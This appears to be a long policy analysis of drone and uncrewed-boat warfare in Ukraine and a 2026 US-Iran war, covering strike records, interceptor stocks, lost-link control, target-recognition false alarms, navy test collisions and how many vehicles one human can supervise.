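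Yet the last success by a surface boat in the BlackSeaNews database dates from August 2024. Russia may have improved its defences or left fewer ships within easy reach. Ukraine also turned to long-range aerial drones. On March 2, 2026, it sent more than 200 drones against Novorossiysk and hit five warships, according to Ukrainian accounts. That is more than 40 drones for every ship hit, though many may have been aimed at other targets. BlackSeaNews lists none of the five as sunk, but the ministry says that one, a minesweeper, sank.

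Unarmed ships were easier targets. Ukraine's drone force said it had struck 136 vessels between July 6 and 15, 2026, most of them in the Sea of Azov. It described them as part of the "shadow fleet" that carries Russian oil in defiance of sanctions. The force claimed hits, not sinkings, although Euromaidan Press' *The Azov Sea wasn’t enough* (2026) calls some of the strikes "kills". The weapons were aerial drones rather than uncrewed boats.

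Russia has copied the explosive boat. In August 2025 its defence ministry announced that a sea drone had sunk the Ukrainian reconnaissance ship Simferopol near the mouth of the Danube, and Ukraine's navy confirmed that the ship had been hit. Jeans reports in *US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran* that Iran used sea drones against oil tankers at least twice in the first weeks of its war with the United States. Both cases suggest that a navy planning to attack with such boats will also have to defend against them.

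### Drones over the front line

On land, Ukrainian commanders said in February 2026 that strike drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of all hits on Russian targets, according to Military Times. The figure is plausible, but it doesn't measure Russian losses or ground held. Drones usually film their strikes, while artillery crews may never learn what their shells did, so a count of hits probably favours drones. It also leaves out shelling that keeps soldiers in their trenches without hitting anyone.

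In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill. At that rate, a unit has to launch an average of 2.5 to 5 drones for each one that arrives, and a single hit often fails to destroy an armoured vehicle. Ukraine makes millions of drones partly because so many are needed for each target destroyed.

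Jamming causes many of the failures. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by live video, and a jammer near the target cuts the radio link as the drone comes close. Hills and buildings can also block the link when the drone descends. Both armies have responded with drones that trail a thin optical cable in place of the radio link. Radio jammers cannot affect the cable, but it adds weight and can snag or break.

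The other response is to let software steer the drone for the last stretch of its flight. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software tracks it in the camera image and steers towards it, with or without a radio link. Kateryna Bondar reported for CSIS in March 2025 that such guidance raised the success rate of Ukrainian drones from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. A unit would then need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. The estimate may reflect good conditions, since smoke, camouflage or a similar vehicle nearby can cause tracking errors.

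Under the Pentagon's definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous, like a fire-and-forget missile. But if the link has failed, the pilot cannot call off the attack when a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

The air war has changed mainly in volume. *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026) reports that Russia announced an aim of up to 1,000 Shahed-type drones a day in 2026. That would be about 15 to 20 times what its Alabuga factory reports making. Russia also sends the drones ahead of its faster missiles so that Ukrainian crews use up ammunition before the missiles arrive.

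### LUCAS and the Corsair against Iran

The United States first used LUCAS, its copy of Iran's Shahed drone, in the opening strikes on Iran on February 28, 2026. Task Force Scorpion Strike, the unit that launched the drones, was less than three months old. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, called LUCAS "indispensable". When a reporter asked what kinds of targets it had hit, he replied "Good ones" (Altman, 2026, *LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Lauded As “Indispensable” By U.S. Admiral*).

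Cooper also said that American forces had fired "countless" one-way attack drones. But later in March, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD’s arsenal of LUCAS drones ‘in the dozens’ amid their combat debut*, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that the LUCAS drone was not yet in full production and that the stock was "in the dozens". At $35,000 each, sixty LUCAS drones cost $2.1 million, about the price of one Tomahawk cruise missile. American forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks in the war, so LUCAS could have replaced very few of them at that stage.

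More LUCAS drones flew in early April, again with no number or target disclosed. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander says ‘hundreds’ of U.S. drones are involved in Iran war* (2026) quotes Cooper as saying that "hundreds" of American drones were taking part, but that figure includes every kind of uncrewed system, including boats and ground vehicles. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had already decided to mass-produce LUCAS. It decided this less than three weeks after the drone's first combat flight, and it has published no results that would let outsiders judge it.

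The EurAsian Times (2026) reports that Cooper said LUCAS had turned the cost-exchange ratio against Iran by making it use expensive air defences against cheap drones. That could well have happened, since Iran's defenders faced the same choice as anyone under a Shahed attack. But there is no public count of the missiles Iran fired at LUCAS, and a few dozen drones could not have used up many.

Losses are equally uncertain. By March 2 a video showed a LUCAS lying in the Iraqi desert, according to Militarnyi's *LUCAS*. Altman describes it as largely intact, with its satellite link hanging by a cable. Iran's army says it has shot down several, including one over the port of Bandar Abbas in October. Iranian media published a photograph of wreckage from that claimed shootdown, but the United States had not confirmed the loss, according to DeCamp's *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone*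 (2026). Iran claimed another on November 24, and The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026) found no American comment. Iran can now study LUCAS, which American engineers developed by taking apart a captured Shahed.

American sea drones first saw combat on July 12, 2026, after a ceasefire that began in April had broken down. Three Corsair boats hit a submarine and ship maintenance facility at the Bandar Abbas naval base, according to Schogol (2026), in *US uses drone boats for first time in latest Iran strikes*. The attack showed that the Navy could get such boats into a defended port. It had little military significance in a wave of strikes on more than 300 targets, and the boats hit a waterfront building, which could not move to avoid them.

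The most praised American drone of the war was expensive. The MQ-9 Reaper is a reusable aircraft whose newer version costs around $30 million, and the Air Force's chief called it the war's "most valuable player" despite its losses, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief* reports. A Reaper can watch a road for many hours and fire several missiles, which no LUCAS can do.

### Iran's barrages

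Iran launched far more drones than the United States did. By March 3, the fourth day of fighting, the United Arab Emirates had detected 812 of them and intercepted 755, or 93 per cent, according to figures from its defence ministry published by Reuters (2026). The other 57 fell on Emirati territory. Only one of 186 ballistic missiles, which are faster and carry more explosive, landed there.

The daily average of drones engaged then fell from about 190 in the first four days to about 44 over the next four weeks, based on the ministry's total of 1,977 by March 31 (Janes, 2026). Iran still sent 36 drones that day. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iranian Ballistic Missiles, Cruise Missiles, and Drones* (2026) attributes the decline to American and Israeli strikes on Iran's forces. Iran may also have been saving drones for a long war.

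On March 1 a single Shahed drone hit a temporary facility at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, killing six American soldiers and injuring at least 30, the worst American loss of the war's first days. According to a letter from US senator Baldwin (2026) to Cooper, survivors said that commanders had moved them there days before from a larger, better defended base to spread troops out and make them harder to hit. They said their own unit had judged the site unsuitable because it lacked defences. The Washington Post reported that there were too few counter-drone systems to send one, while Hegseth told the Senate that nobody had denied a request.

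Those accounts conflict, but dispersal had clearly moved the soldiers away from the larger base's defences. The Navy will run the same risk when it spreads missiles across many lightly defended vessels.

Horowitz and Kahn write that Iran's drones also destroyed some American radars, but that the barrages did not stop the American campaign. Park's CSIS analysis, *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, concludes that the barrages caused casualties and extensive damage to bases without reducing American and allied operations. The defenders used many interceptors to achieve that result. According to Zelenskyy, forces in the Middle East fired more Patriots in three days than Ukraine had in four years.

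The American stock of THAAD interceptors fell by about 38 per cent, leaving between 234 and 278, according to the CSIS estimate in Army Times (2026). In May, Small Wars Journal's *Part 4* (2026) had given a much lower figure, with 30 to 40 per cent of the pre-war stock remaining. The difference shows that outsiders can only roughly estimate a secret inventory.

The United States gets only part of the factory's output of new Patriots, because other countries buy them too. It received only 172 in fiscal year 2026, according to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026). At that rate, it would need almost nine years to replace those it had fired by July, compared with two and a half if it received the factory's full output. Planned production increases would shorten this considerably.

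### Inquiries into civilian harm

The known inquiries into civilian deaths from American strikes on Iran concern missiles rather than cheap drones. On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed at least 165 civilians, many of them children. The military opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, an official told Michigan Public (2026). The weapon appears to have been a Tomahawk, and a munitions analyst told NPR (2026) that the most likely cause was an intelligence failure in choosing the target. In September, officials were investigating whether an American missile had missed its target and hit a wedding, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

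If the analyst is right, the missile in the first case flew to the coordinates people had given it, and those coordinates were wrong. A LUCAS given the same coordinates would have hit the same school, with a smaller explosion. In the second case, people had reportedly checked the target's location several times, but those checks would not help if the weapon then went astray.

The only friendly-fire incident that US Central Command has listed from the first weeks involved three F-15s, which are crewed fighters. The lack of a known LUCAS case is weak evidence that the drone has harmed no civilians, because the military does not disclose where LUCAS has struck. A family in Iran or a reporter in Washington would struggle to connect a particular explosion to the drone.

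The Washington Times (2026) reports that a LUCAS can finish its route to a target when jammed and strike without human oversight. Kahn, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, told the newspaper that it "is not an autonomous weapon system", because continuing to a target through jamming is a narrow function. That is right if a person chose the specific target before launch. The public record doesn't show whether a person did so for every strike, and Marks would discuss the drone's AI only in a closed session.

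### A revolution or an adaptation

Horowitz and Kahn argue that these wars have begun an era of "precise mass", in which even poor states and armed groups can field accurate weapons in very large numbers. Accuracy used to be expensive, so armies had to choose between a few guided missiles and many unguided shells. Commercial electronics and cheap guidance have removed much of that trade-off. Horowitz and Kahn expect precise mass to become as ordinary a part of war as the machine gun or the tank, and criticise the United States for spending less than 0.5 per cent of its defence budget on fielding it.

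Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, made the opposing case in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023, arguing that the war in Ukraine looked much like earlier ones. Armies were losing tanks at rates familiar from the world wars, and those that dug in, dispersed and combined their weapons well could still survive and sometimes advance. New weapons had made exposed troops more vulnerable, as new weapons had for a century, and soldiers had adapted.

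The two sides disagree more about what would count as a revolution than about what drones do. Horowitz and Kahn themselves describe drones as replacements for artillery, cruise missiles, torpedoes and scouting aircraft. The explosive boat also has a clear precedent. In June 1918 a small Italian torpedo boat sank the Austro-Hungarian battleship Szent István. Ukraine's explosive boats carry no crew, travel hundreds of kilometres and let their operators watch the target until impact.

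Biddle's evidence has aged, since he wrote before drones accounted for most Ukrainian hits. Armies now use guided weapons, which they once saved for tanks, against supply trucks and single soldiers. But neither side in Ukraine has achieved a decisive breakthrough with drones, and Iran's thousands of drones did not drive American forces from the region. The strongest case for a revolution is at sea, where Ukraine, with almost no navy, forced a much larger Russian fleet away from its main base, though it needed missiles as well as drones. Overall, drones have let more forces afford precise attacks and carry them out more often, but have had less effect on who wins.

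### What would carry over to the Pacific

Geography helped Ukraine in ways it would not help in a Pacific war. Turkey closed the Bosporus to warships in February 2022, which Sutton says kept Russia from bringing in one or two more cruisers of the Moskva's class. Boșneagu ties the campaign's lessons to a semi-enclosed sea under the Montreux Convention, the treaty that governs passage through the Turkish straits. In a war over Taiwan, China could bring in ships from any port on its coast and repair them in its own yards.

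Distance matters even more. Ukraine's security council claims a range of up to 1,500 kilometres for its boats, and LUCAS can reportedly fly about 800 kilometres. Guam, the nearest large military base on US soil, is about 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan. American forces would therefore have to launch either weapon from ships, from allied territory such as Japan's southern islands, or from Taiwan itself, all within range of Chinese missiles. Taiwan's own forces are in a situation more like Ukraine's, since an invasion fleet would have to come to them.

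The targets would also differ. Many of the Russian ships were in port, at anchor or near the coast when Ukraine hit them, and the Corsairs struck a building. These attacks provide little evidence about whether drones could find and hit a warship moving across open ocean with its escorts. They are more relevant to attacks on ports, airfields, radars and fuel depots, which both sides in a Pacific war would have within reach of enemy drones.

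The drain on weapon stocks is the lesson of the war with Iran that best applies to a war with China. Park warns that the interceptors fired against Iran have left the United States less ready for such a war for some years, and the fighting with Iran had not ended by late November. China has many more missiles than Iran had, and the United States could not count on destroying their launchers in the first weeks. Cheap attack drones would not replace the missing Patriot interceptors. They would be useful only if factories had built them beforehand, and the United States had a few dozen when the war with Iran began.

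## How a machine is controlled from launch to strike

An armed uncrewed boat and an attack drone go through the same stages: tasking, launch, transit, search, identification, the decision to attack, the strike or recall, and the report afterwards. People take part in every stage, but they make some decisions hours before the machine acts on them. Two simplified examples show when people make these decisions. One is a medium USV that patrols a strait with a container of four missiles, looking for enemy warships. The other is a one-way attack drone with a camera, which a crew on land launches at a radar truck 500 kilometres away.

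### Tasking, launch and transit

A commander first decides what each machine is for. The USV's operators enter a patrol area, a time limit and the kinds of vessel to report, and set when the USV may use its radar and radio. The Navy would like the USV to adjust its own transmissions to follow those settings, according to the 2025 solicitation reprinted by the Congressional Research Service. The drone's planners enter the truck's position, a route and a description that the software can compare with the camera image. The software can check whether the drone has enough fuel for the plan, but not whether the intelligence behind the plan is right, so the drone will fly to the position entered even if the truck has left.

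Before launch, the software tests the sensors, engine and navigation and shows the results to the crew, who decide whether to go ahead. If the tests do not cover a fault, the machine launches with it. Some faults show up immediately. In exercises in Alaska in the summer of 2025, prototype drones frequently failed to launch, and others missed their targets or crashed, according to Responsible Statecraft.

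During the transit, the software steers and sends back the machine's position, fuel level and engine readings. The operator mostly watches, but can take over or change the task. In Ukrainska Pravda's *The war at sea rages on* (2025), a member of a Ukrainian unit recalls that its Magura boats had a different target one night in February 2024. New intelligence then showed the Russian landing ship Tsezar Kunikov moving towards them, so the operators redirected the boats and sank the ship. During transit, a false navigation signal can lead either machine off its route, and a USV can run into another ship.

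### Search, identification and attack

In the strait, the USV's radar and cameras pick up the vessels within range. The software groups these detections into contacts, estimates what each one is and sends the operator a list, with pictures if the link can carry them. The operator never sees anything the software has discarded. The drone searches only in the last minutes of its flight, when the truck should be in view. If the truck has gone, the software may find nothing, or it may pick out a similar vehicle.

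To identify a target, the software gives each object a label and a score for how well it matches the examples used in training. A person can add information the software lacks, such as a report that a suspicious ship has been unloading fish at the same port all week. The person also needs to see the object. Sidharth Kaushal, an analyst quoted in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025), explains that satellite antennas on sea drones help operators steer and view the video they use to classify targets. If the satellite link fails, the operator can no longer steer the drone or see the video.

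If the USV finds a warship, an officer with authority to fire considers the contact, the rules of engagement and the risk to other ships before ordering the launch. The software passes the target's position to the missile. If that position is ten minutes old, a warship moving at 20 knots may be six kilometres away. If the link works, the drone's operator looks at the truck on a screen and confirms the attack or calls it off. Without a link, the person who launched the drone has already made the decision. According to *Ukraine Develops Aquatic Drones*, three to five of Ukraine's Magura V5 boats can surround a ship autonomously, while people detonate them from a console the size of a laptop.

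An operator can easily recall the USV until it fires, because it can return with its missiles unused. The drone's operator may be able to divert it to crash somewhere empty, but has little time. A drone as fast as a Shahed covers a kilometre in about 20 seconds. If a bus stops beside the truck when the drone is a kilometre away, the operator has those 20 seconds, minus any delay on the link, to notice the bus, decide what to do and send the command.

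After the attack, the USV can report that it fired, but its missile lands far beyond its sensors, so an aircraft or satellite has to check the result. The one-way drone destroys its camera when it hits. If its last images do not arrive, the commander has to decide whether to send another drone at a radar that may already be destroyed or leave it alone when it may still work. An investigator would also lack those images. The U.S. Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to use technologies and data that its staff can audit, but a one-way drone's records are destroyed with it unless it transmits them first.

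### The price of staying in contact

A constant link lets people redirect a weapon, check its target and call it back. But the enemy can jam the link or use the machine's transmissions to find it. An uncrewed surface vessel that streams video all day is easier to locate than a silent one, which undermines the Navy's plan to hide its missiles by spreading them out.

The company that provides the link can also fail or refuse to provide it. Ukraine's Magura and Sea Baby boats probably depend on GPS and on Starlink, the American satellite internet service, according to Clark in *Sea Drones Russia Ukraine War Inspire New Tactics*. In September 2022, five early boats, each carrying 108 kilograms of explosive, were on their way to attack a Russian frigate at Sevastopol when they lost their Starlink connection about 70 kilometres from the target, Kyiv Post reports. The later Magura V5 would take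 about an hour and three-quarters to cover that distance at cruising speed. In 2026, the blocking of Russia's Starlink access disrupted its plans for more sea drones, according to an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry cited by Khomenko in *Losing Starlink Broke Down Russia’s Plans for Black Sea Drone Fleet Campaign*.

A machine that needs no link avoids these problems but has to carry its decision rules on board. The drone's rule might be to attack a radar truck of a certain shape, within a certain square kilometre, before six o'clock. If the people who wrote the rule did not allow for an ambulance parked beside the truck, the drone will attack anyway, whereas an operator watching the video might not.

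Reuters reported in August 2025 that Ukraine's sea drones were mainly remote-controlled and cost close to $250,000 each, while the United States wanted boats that could move in swarms without human command, at up to a few million dollars each. Ukraine has had a satellite connection for most of its attacks, but American planners expect China to attack their satellite links, which explains much of the difference in ambition.

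Some control arrangements fall between a constant link and no link. A vessel can listen for orders without transmitting, which makes it harder to find and still lets its operators recall it. But the operators cannot tell whether it received an order, or even whether it has sunk. A vessel can also send short reports at intervals, but its operators then make decisions using information that may be an hour old.

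### When contact is lost

Satellite links drop out often, so planners have to decide how long a silence counts as a lost link and how the machine should then respond. A ten-second limit will make machines repeatedly abandon their missions over brief dropouts. If the limit is ten minutes, a drone at a Shahed's speed will fly about 31 kilometres before it responds, and a USV at 25 knots will sail nearly eight.

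| Response | What a person decides in advance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The mission matters less than keeping control, and the route home is safe | An enemy can end any mission by jamming |
| Wait | Where to wait, for how long, and what to do afterwards | The machine uses up fuel and is easier to find or steal |
| Continue the transit | The machine may keep moving but may not fire | It arrives after the situation has changed, perhaps after a ceasefire |
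| Continue the attack | The chosen target will still be lawful and worth hitting on arrival | Nobody can stop the attack if civilians move in |

A one-way drone usually cannot land, so its planners choose mainly between continuing the attack and crashing it somewhere harmless. The flight to the radar truck takes about 2.7 hours at a Shahed's speed. A planner who chooses to continue therefore has to predict what will be at the target coordinates nearly three hours later, which is much easier for a bridge than for a truck.

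The Navy's 2025 solicitation includes, among its requirements for autonomous manoeuvre, that a vessel "safely continue the mission" after losing contact. But an armed vessel's mission may include firing its missiles, and the solicitation does not specify whether it could do that without contact. Letting a scout continue is fairly safe, since it can keep watching and report when the link returns. An armed vessel could also keep watching, and fire only after a person gives a new order. The Navy could remove the ambiguity by requiring this.

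In 2012 the US Department of Defense required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version of the policy omits this explicit requirement. The omission has a limited effect, because a weapon designed to choose new targets on its own would no longer count as semi-autonomous and would normally need approval from senior officials.

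The 2023 directive also requires weapons to complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or request further input from the operator. If the link is dead, such a weapon must stop, because it cannot request input. But an approved autonomous weapon may keep attacking without a link as long as it stays within its limits. Narrow limits therefore replace much of the control that a supervisor would otherwise provide. For example, limiting an attack to one hour and one square kilometre leaves far less room for mistakes than allowing it a week and a whole strait.

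### Why most alarms can be wrong

Recognition software can miss a hostile vessel or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless one. The share of its alarms that are correct depends on how often it makes each mistake and on the base rate, which is the proportion of vessels in the area that are hostile.

Suppose an area contains 1,000 vessels, of which 10 are hostile. The software detects 95 per cent of the hostile vessels and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. These rates are illustrative, but software that achieved them would seem accurate.

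| | Flagged as hostile | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile vessels | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless vessels | 19.8 | 970.2 | 990 |
| Total | 29.3 | 970.7 | 1,000 |

On average, 9.5 of the 29.3 alarms are correct, or about a third. A commander who attacked every flagged vessel would hit about two harmless ones for each hostile one. The software correctly classifies about 95 per cent of hostile vessels and 98 per cent of harmless ones, but there are 99 times as many harmless vessels, so false alarms outnumber correct ones.

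Tests can hide this problem. If engineers tried the same software on 500 pictures of warships and 500 of other ships, it would flag 475 warships and 10 others, so 98 per cent of its alarms would be correct. In a busy strait, only 32 per cent of the same software's alarms would be correct. To reach 95 per cent there, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.05 per cent, one-fortieth of the rate in the example.

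Operators can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score before the software flags a vessel, but the software will then miss more hostile vessels. The directive accepts some error. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as avoiding all risk by never attacking.

A second check helps more if it is independent of the first. If an independent system with the same error rates examined the 29.3 flagged vessels, it would on average flag 9.0 hostile vessels and 0.4 harmless ones again, so about 96 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. A person with a clear picture and enough time can provide that check, but is less able to do so while supervising many machines. Running the same software again on a similar picture adds almost nothing, because a fishing boat that resembled a missile boat in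 the first picture will probably resemble one in the next.

### One fault in every copy

The same dependence affects large groups of machines. Suppose each of 1,000 drones has a 2 per cent chance of attacking the wrong object on any day. If their mistakes are unrelated, there will be about 20 wrong attacks a day, and usually between 11 and 29. Suppose instead that they all run the same software and meet the same conditions, and that a kind of haze missing from the training data causes them all to attack the wrong object on 2 per cent of days. The average is still 20 wrong attacks a day, but there are 1,000 on each hazy day and none on the other days.

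Real cases would fall between these extremes, since drones see their targets from different angles and at different times. But current purchasing plans suggest that more drones will share software. According to Defense One, DAWG wants software that can go onto any cheap drone frame, and Shield AI is to fit its Hivemind pilot software to LUCAS. Buying drones from several manufacturers protects against a bad engine or battery, but not against a recognition fault if the drones all use the same software.

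An enemy can also exploit shared faults. A decoy that fools one drone will probably fool every copy, and Iran has LUCAS wreckage that it can examine for such faults.

Shared software lets engineers correct a fault once and send the correction to the whole fleet. Before an autonomous weapon enters service, the directive requires proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. It also calls for suitable testing after later changes, so that an update does not weaken important safety features. These two requirements are harder to meet together when companies retrain software nightly, as the manager of Drone Dominance suggested they might, and a bad update could then reach every drone by morning.

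### Collisions off California

Two accidents in 2025 involved simpler failures than errors in target recognition. On June 23, during a US Navy test off California, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat made by BlackSea Technologies. Someone sent "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). The uncrewed boat accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain unhurt.

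In July, during another test, an uncrewed boat stopped unexpectedly. While officials tried to fix its software, a second boat hit its starboard side at speed, rode over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the crash and identified the manufacturers as Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive judged from the footage that the drifting boat was probably a Saronic Corsair, the type that later attacked Bandar Abbas, and that the other was probably BlackSea's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC).

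The best available explanation comes from one anonymous person with direct knowledge, who told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause. The pause in the L3Harris contract does not by itself prove that the company's software, which controlled some of the vessels, was at fault, and L3Harris said it stood behind its product.

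That explanation leaves open the more important question of why the moving boat did not turn away. A stalled engine or software fault can stop any boat, and other vessels are supposed to keep clear of one that cannot manoeuvre. The moving boat's sensors may have failed to detect the stationary one, its software may not have acted on the detection, or an operator may have been steering, since GARCs can run under either autonomous or remote control. BlackSea had delivered more than 100 GARCs by August 2025, so a fault in the standard software could have been in many other boats.

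The Navy wants its larger vessels to avoid collisions even in poor visibility and when their orders forbid them to transmit. A vessel under such orders cannot use radar, which works by transmitting, so it must rely mainly on cameras and on listening for other ships' signals. Each vessel should also classify others under the international collision rules, which give different duties to a motor vessel, a sailing vessel and a boat that is fishing. A classification error can therefore cause a collision even if the vessel has seen the other ship in time.

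### Directing a mixed group

Replicator's managers had struggled to find software that could direct machines from different companies together. According to ExecutiveGov, the Defense Innovation Unit had asked companies to supply screens for managing hundreds of vehicles, tools for planning missions and managing communications, and a way to combine detections from several sensors into a single track for each target.

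When three drones detect the same ship, combining their detections lets the operator see one ship instead of three. It can also merge two ships into one, giving a warship and the ferry beside it the same label. If the drones share a recognition fault, the operator sees a target that three sensors appear to have confirmed.

On January 13, 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, DAWG and the Navy opened a $100 million prize challenge for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would turn a commander's spoken or written orders into instructions for each vehicle. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then DAWG's director, said people should be able to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities instead of "clicking through menus or programming behaviors". He added that the human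 had to keep a clear understanding of what the system was doing and why.

According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026), companies had to be ready for tests within 10 days of selection, and harder stages would follow over six months. One sample order is for vehicles 1 to 5 to form a diagonal line. Another is for them to hold their position, save battery and wait for further orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo".

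Soldiers routinely give each other orders like the second one, but it does not define a threat or specify what the vehicles should do if one crosses the line. A commander may want a warning, but the software might plan an attack. Because the order is conditional, the vehicles might act on it long after the commander has stopped paying attention to them. The software could reduce this risk by showing its plan, including any use of weapons, and waiting for approval before it sends instructions to the vehicles.

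Voice control suits soldiers who need their hands and eyes free, and one company, Primordial, says it has tested voice-controlled drones with Army special operators. But noise adds another source of error, since the system can reverse an order by missing the word "don't" or send it to the wrong boat by getting a number wrong.

Under the challenge's guidance, the software must also work when connections come and go, and may eventually have to run without access to remote servers. It must show operators how much contact they really have, "preventing false assumptions of control". This requirement is sensible because an operator who sees a boat on the map at its last reported position may think it is under control when it has been out of contact for an hour.

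Even in a short demonstration, it is sometimes unclear who selects the targets. On January 8 the Pentagon ran its first Swarm Forge experiment, in which a lead drone and three expendable ones struck three mock tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said that the lead drone would "identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that one person had designated the targets and left the details to the software. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the group was semi-autonomous if Auterion is right, but autonomous if the lead drone chose the tanks. The accounts are compatible if "identify" meant finding tanks that the operator had already selected, but a viewer could not tell that from the narration.

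TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice controlled AI drones* describes true military swarming as largely unproven in combat. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that in November 2026, ten months after the challenge opened, the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced and that it would publish the results when the challenge ended. The most useful results would include how often the software misinterpreted an order and how often operators noticed before the vehicles acted. The anonymous source blamed the California accidents on communication failures, which arose between boats and separately supplied software. An orchestrator for mixed fleets would need many more such connections.

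## How many machines one person can supervise

Software such as the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator would let one person direct a large mixed fleet. The fleet's maximum size depends on how often each vehicle needs attention and how long the person spends on it each time. Researchers use the term fan-out for the number of vehicles one operator can supervise without neglecting any.

### The fan-out formula

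In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate fan-out from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to check the vehicle and give it new instructions.

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If an uncrewed boat can patrol for 300 seconds unattended and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can spend 30 seconds on each of ten other boats while the first patrols. The fan-out, or number of boats one operator can supervise, is therefore 11.

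This assumes that the operator is free whenever a boat needs help. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) also counted the time vehicles spend waiting. According to MIT course slides (2009), a vehicle waits because the operator is working out a solution, is busy with another vehicle, or has not yet responded to a new situation. If each boat waits 30 seconds, the divisor rises from 30 to 60 and fan-out falls from 11 to 6.

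In simulations with uncrewed aircraft, the predicted number of vehicles one person could supervise fell by up to 67 per cent when the prediction included the time vehicles spent waiting for the operator's attention. This was mainly because operators had lost track of the situation. The reduction was 36 per cent even with a highly automated system in which operators handled only exceptions.

The formula also treats neglect time as a property of the machine, although it depends partly on the operator. Olsen and Goodrich point out that operators who distrust a robot intervene sooner, which shortens the measured neglect time even though the robot has not changed. The 2025 dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* argues that older models are too optimistic partly because they mix up robot capability and human behaviour in this way.

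A worse problem for armed vehicles is that fan-out doesn't measure whether the operator checks anything. Cutting the time spent on each boat from 30 seconds to three raises fan-out from 11 to 101, even if the operator has stopped checking. A high fan-out is therefore good only if someone has first decided what the operator must do in each interaction.

### A hundred targets in ten minutes

Fan-out is a useful measure for steady work such as patrolling, where vehicles need attention at different times and a short delay does little harm. It is a poor measure for an attack, because machines launched together to overwhelm a defence will find their targets, and need attention, at about the same time.

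If 100 machines each present one target within the same ten minutes, a single supervisor who does nothing else has six seconds for each on average. That may be enough to recognise a warship in a clear picture, but not to compare the picture with an intelligence report or ask a colleague about a ferry beside the ship.

Six seconds per target is also only an average. If the targets appear at random and each decision takes exactly five seconds, standard queueing theory predicts that a target will wait an average of 12.5 seconds before the supervisor looks at it. A drone as fast as a Shahed would fly about 640 metres in that time. If a careful look takes 30 seconds, the supervisor can examine only 20 of the 100 targets.

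### The OFFSET field trials

The largest field trials of one person directing many robots were part of a DARPA programme called OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), which sent small drones and ground robots into mock towns at US military training sites. Two teams took part in the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, answer their title's question with a firm yes. Their team's commander worked in a virtual-reality headset, in a room with no view of the vehicles. Missions had phases, such as gathering information, finding a "high-value target" and securing it. The commander started prepared plans and chose from a menu of tasks, such as surveying a building, and the software could assign the vehicles and planned their routes. Adams compares these tasks to a quarterback's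 plays in an interview, Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*

The researchers measured the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, and on some shifts speech and noise. An algorithm turned these readings into a workload score every five seconds. A score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable scores, about 3 per cent, reached that level. The longest spell of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

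That is a small part of a shift of up to three and a half hours, but a drone flying at a Shahed's speed would cover 13 kilometres in that time. The overloads tended to come at difficult moments. They made up 16 per cent of the scores in the first 35 minutes of a demonstration for visitors, when the commander was trying to keep as many vehicles moving as possible.

Only two people served as commander, and both had helped develop the system. The researchers could not track the commanders' eyes inside the headset, so for the visual part of the workload they used a figure from a model of one person supervising one large drone. This is a serious gap because the commander's job consists largely of watching.

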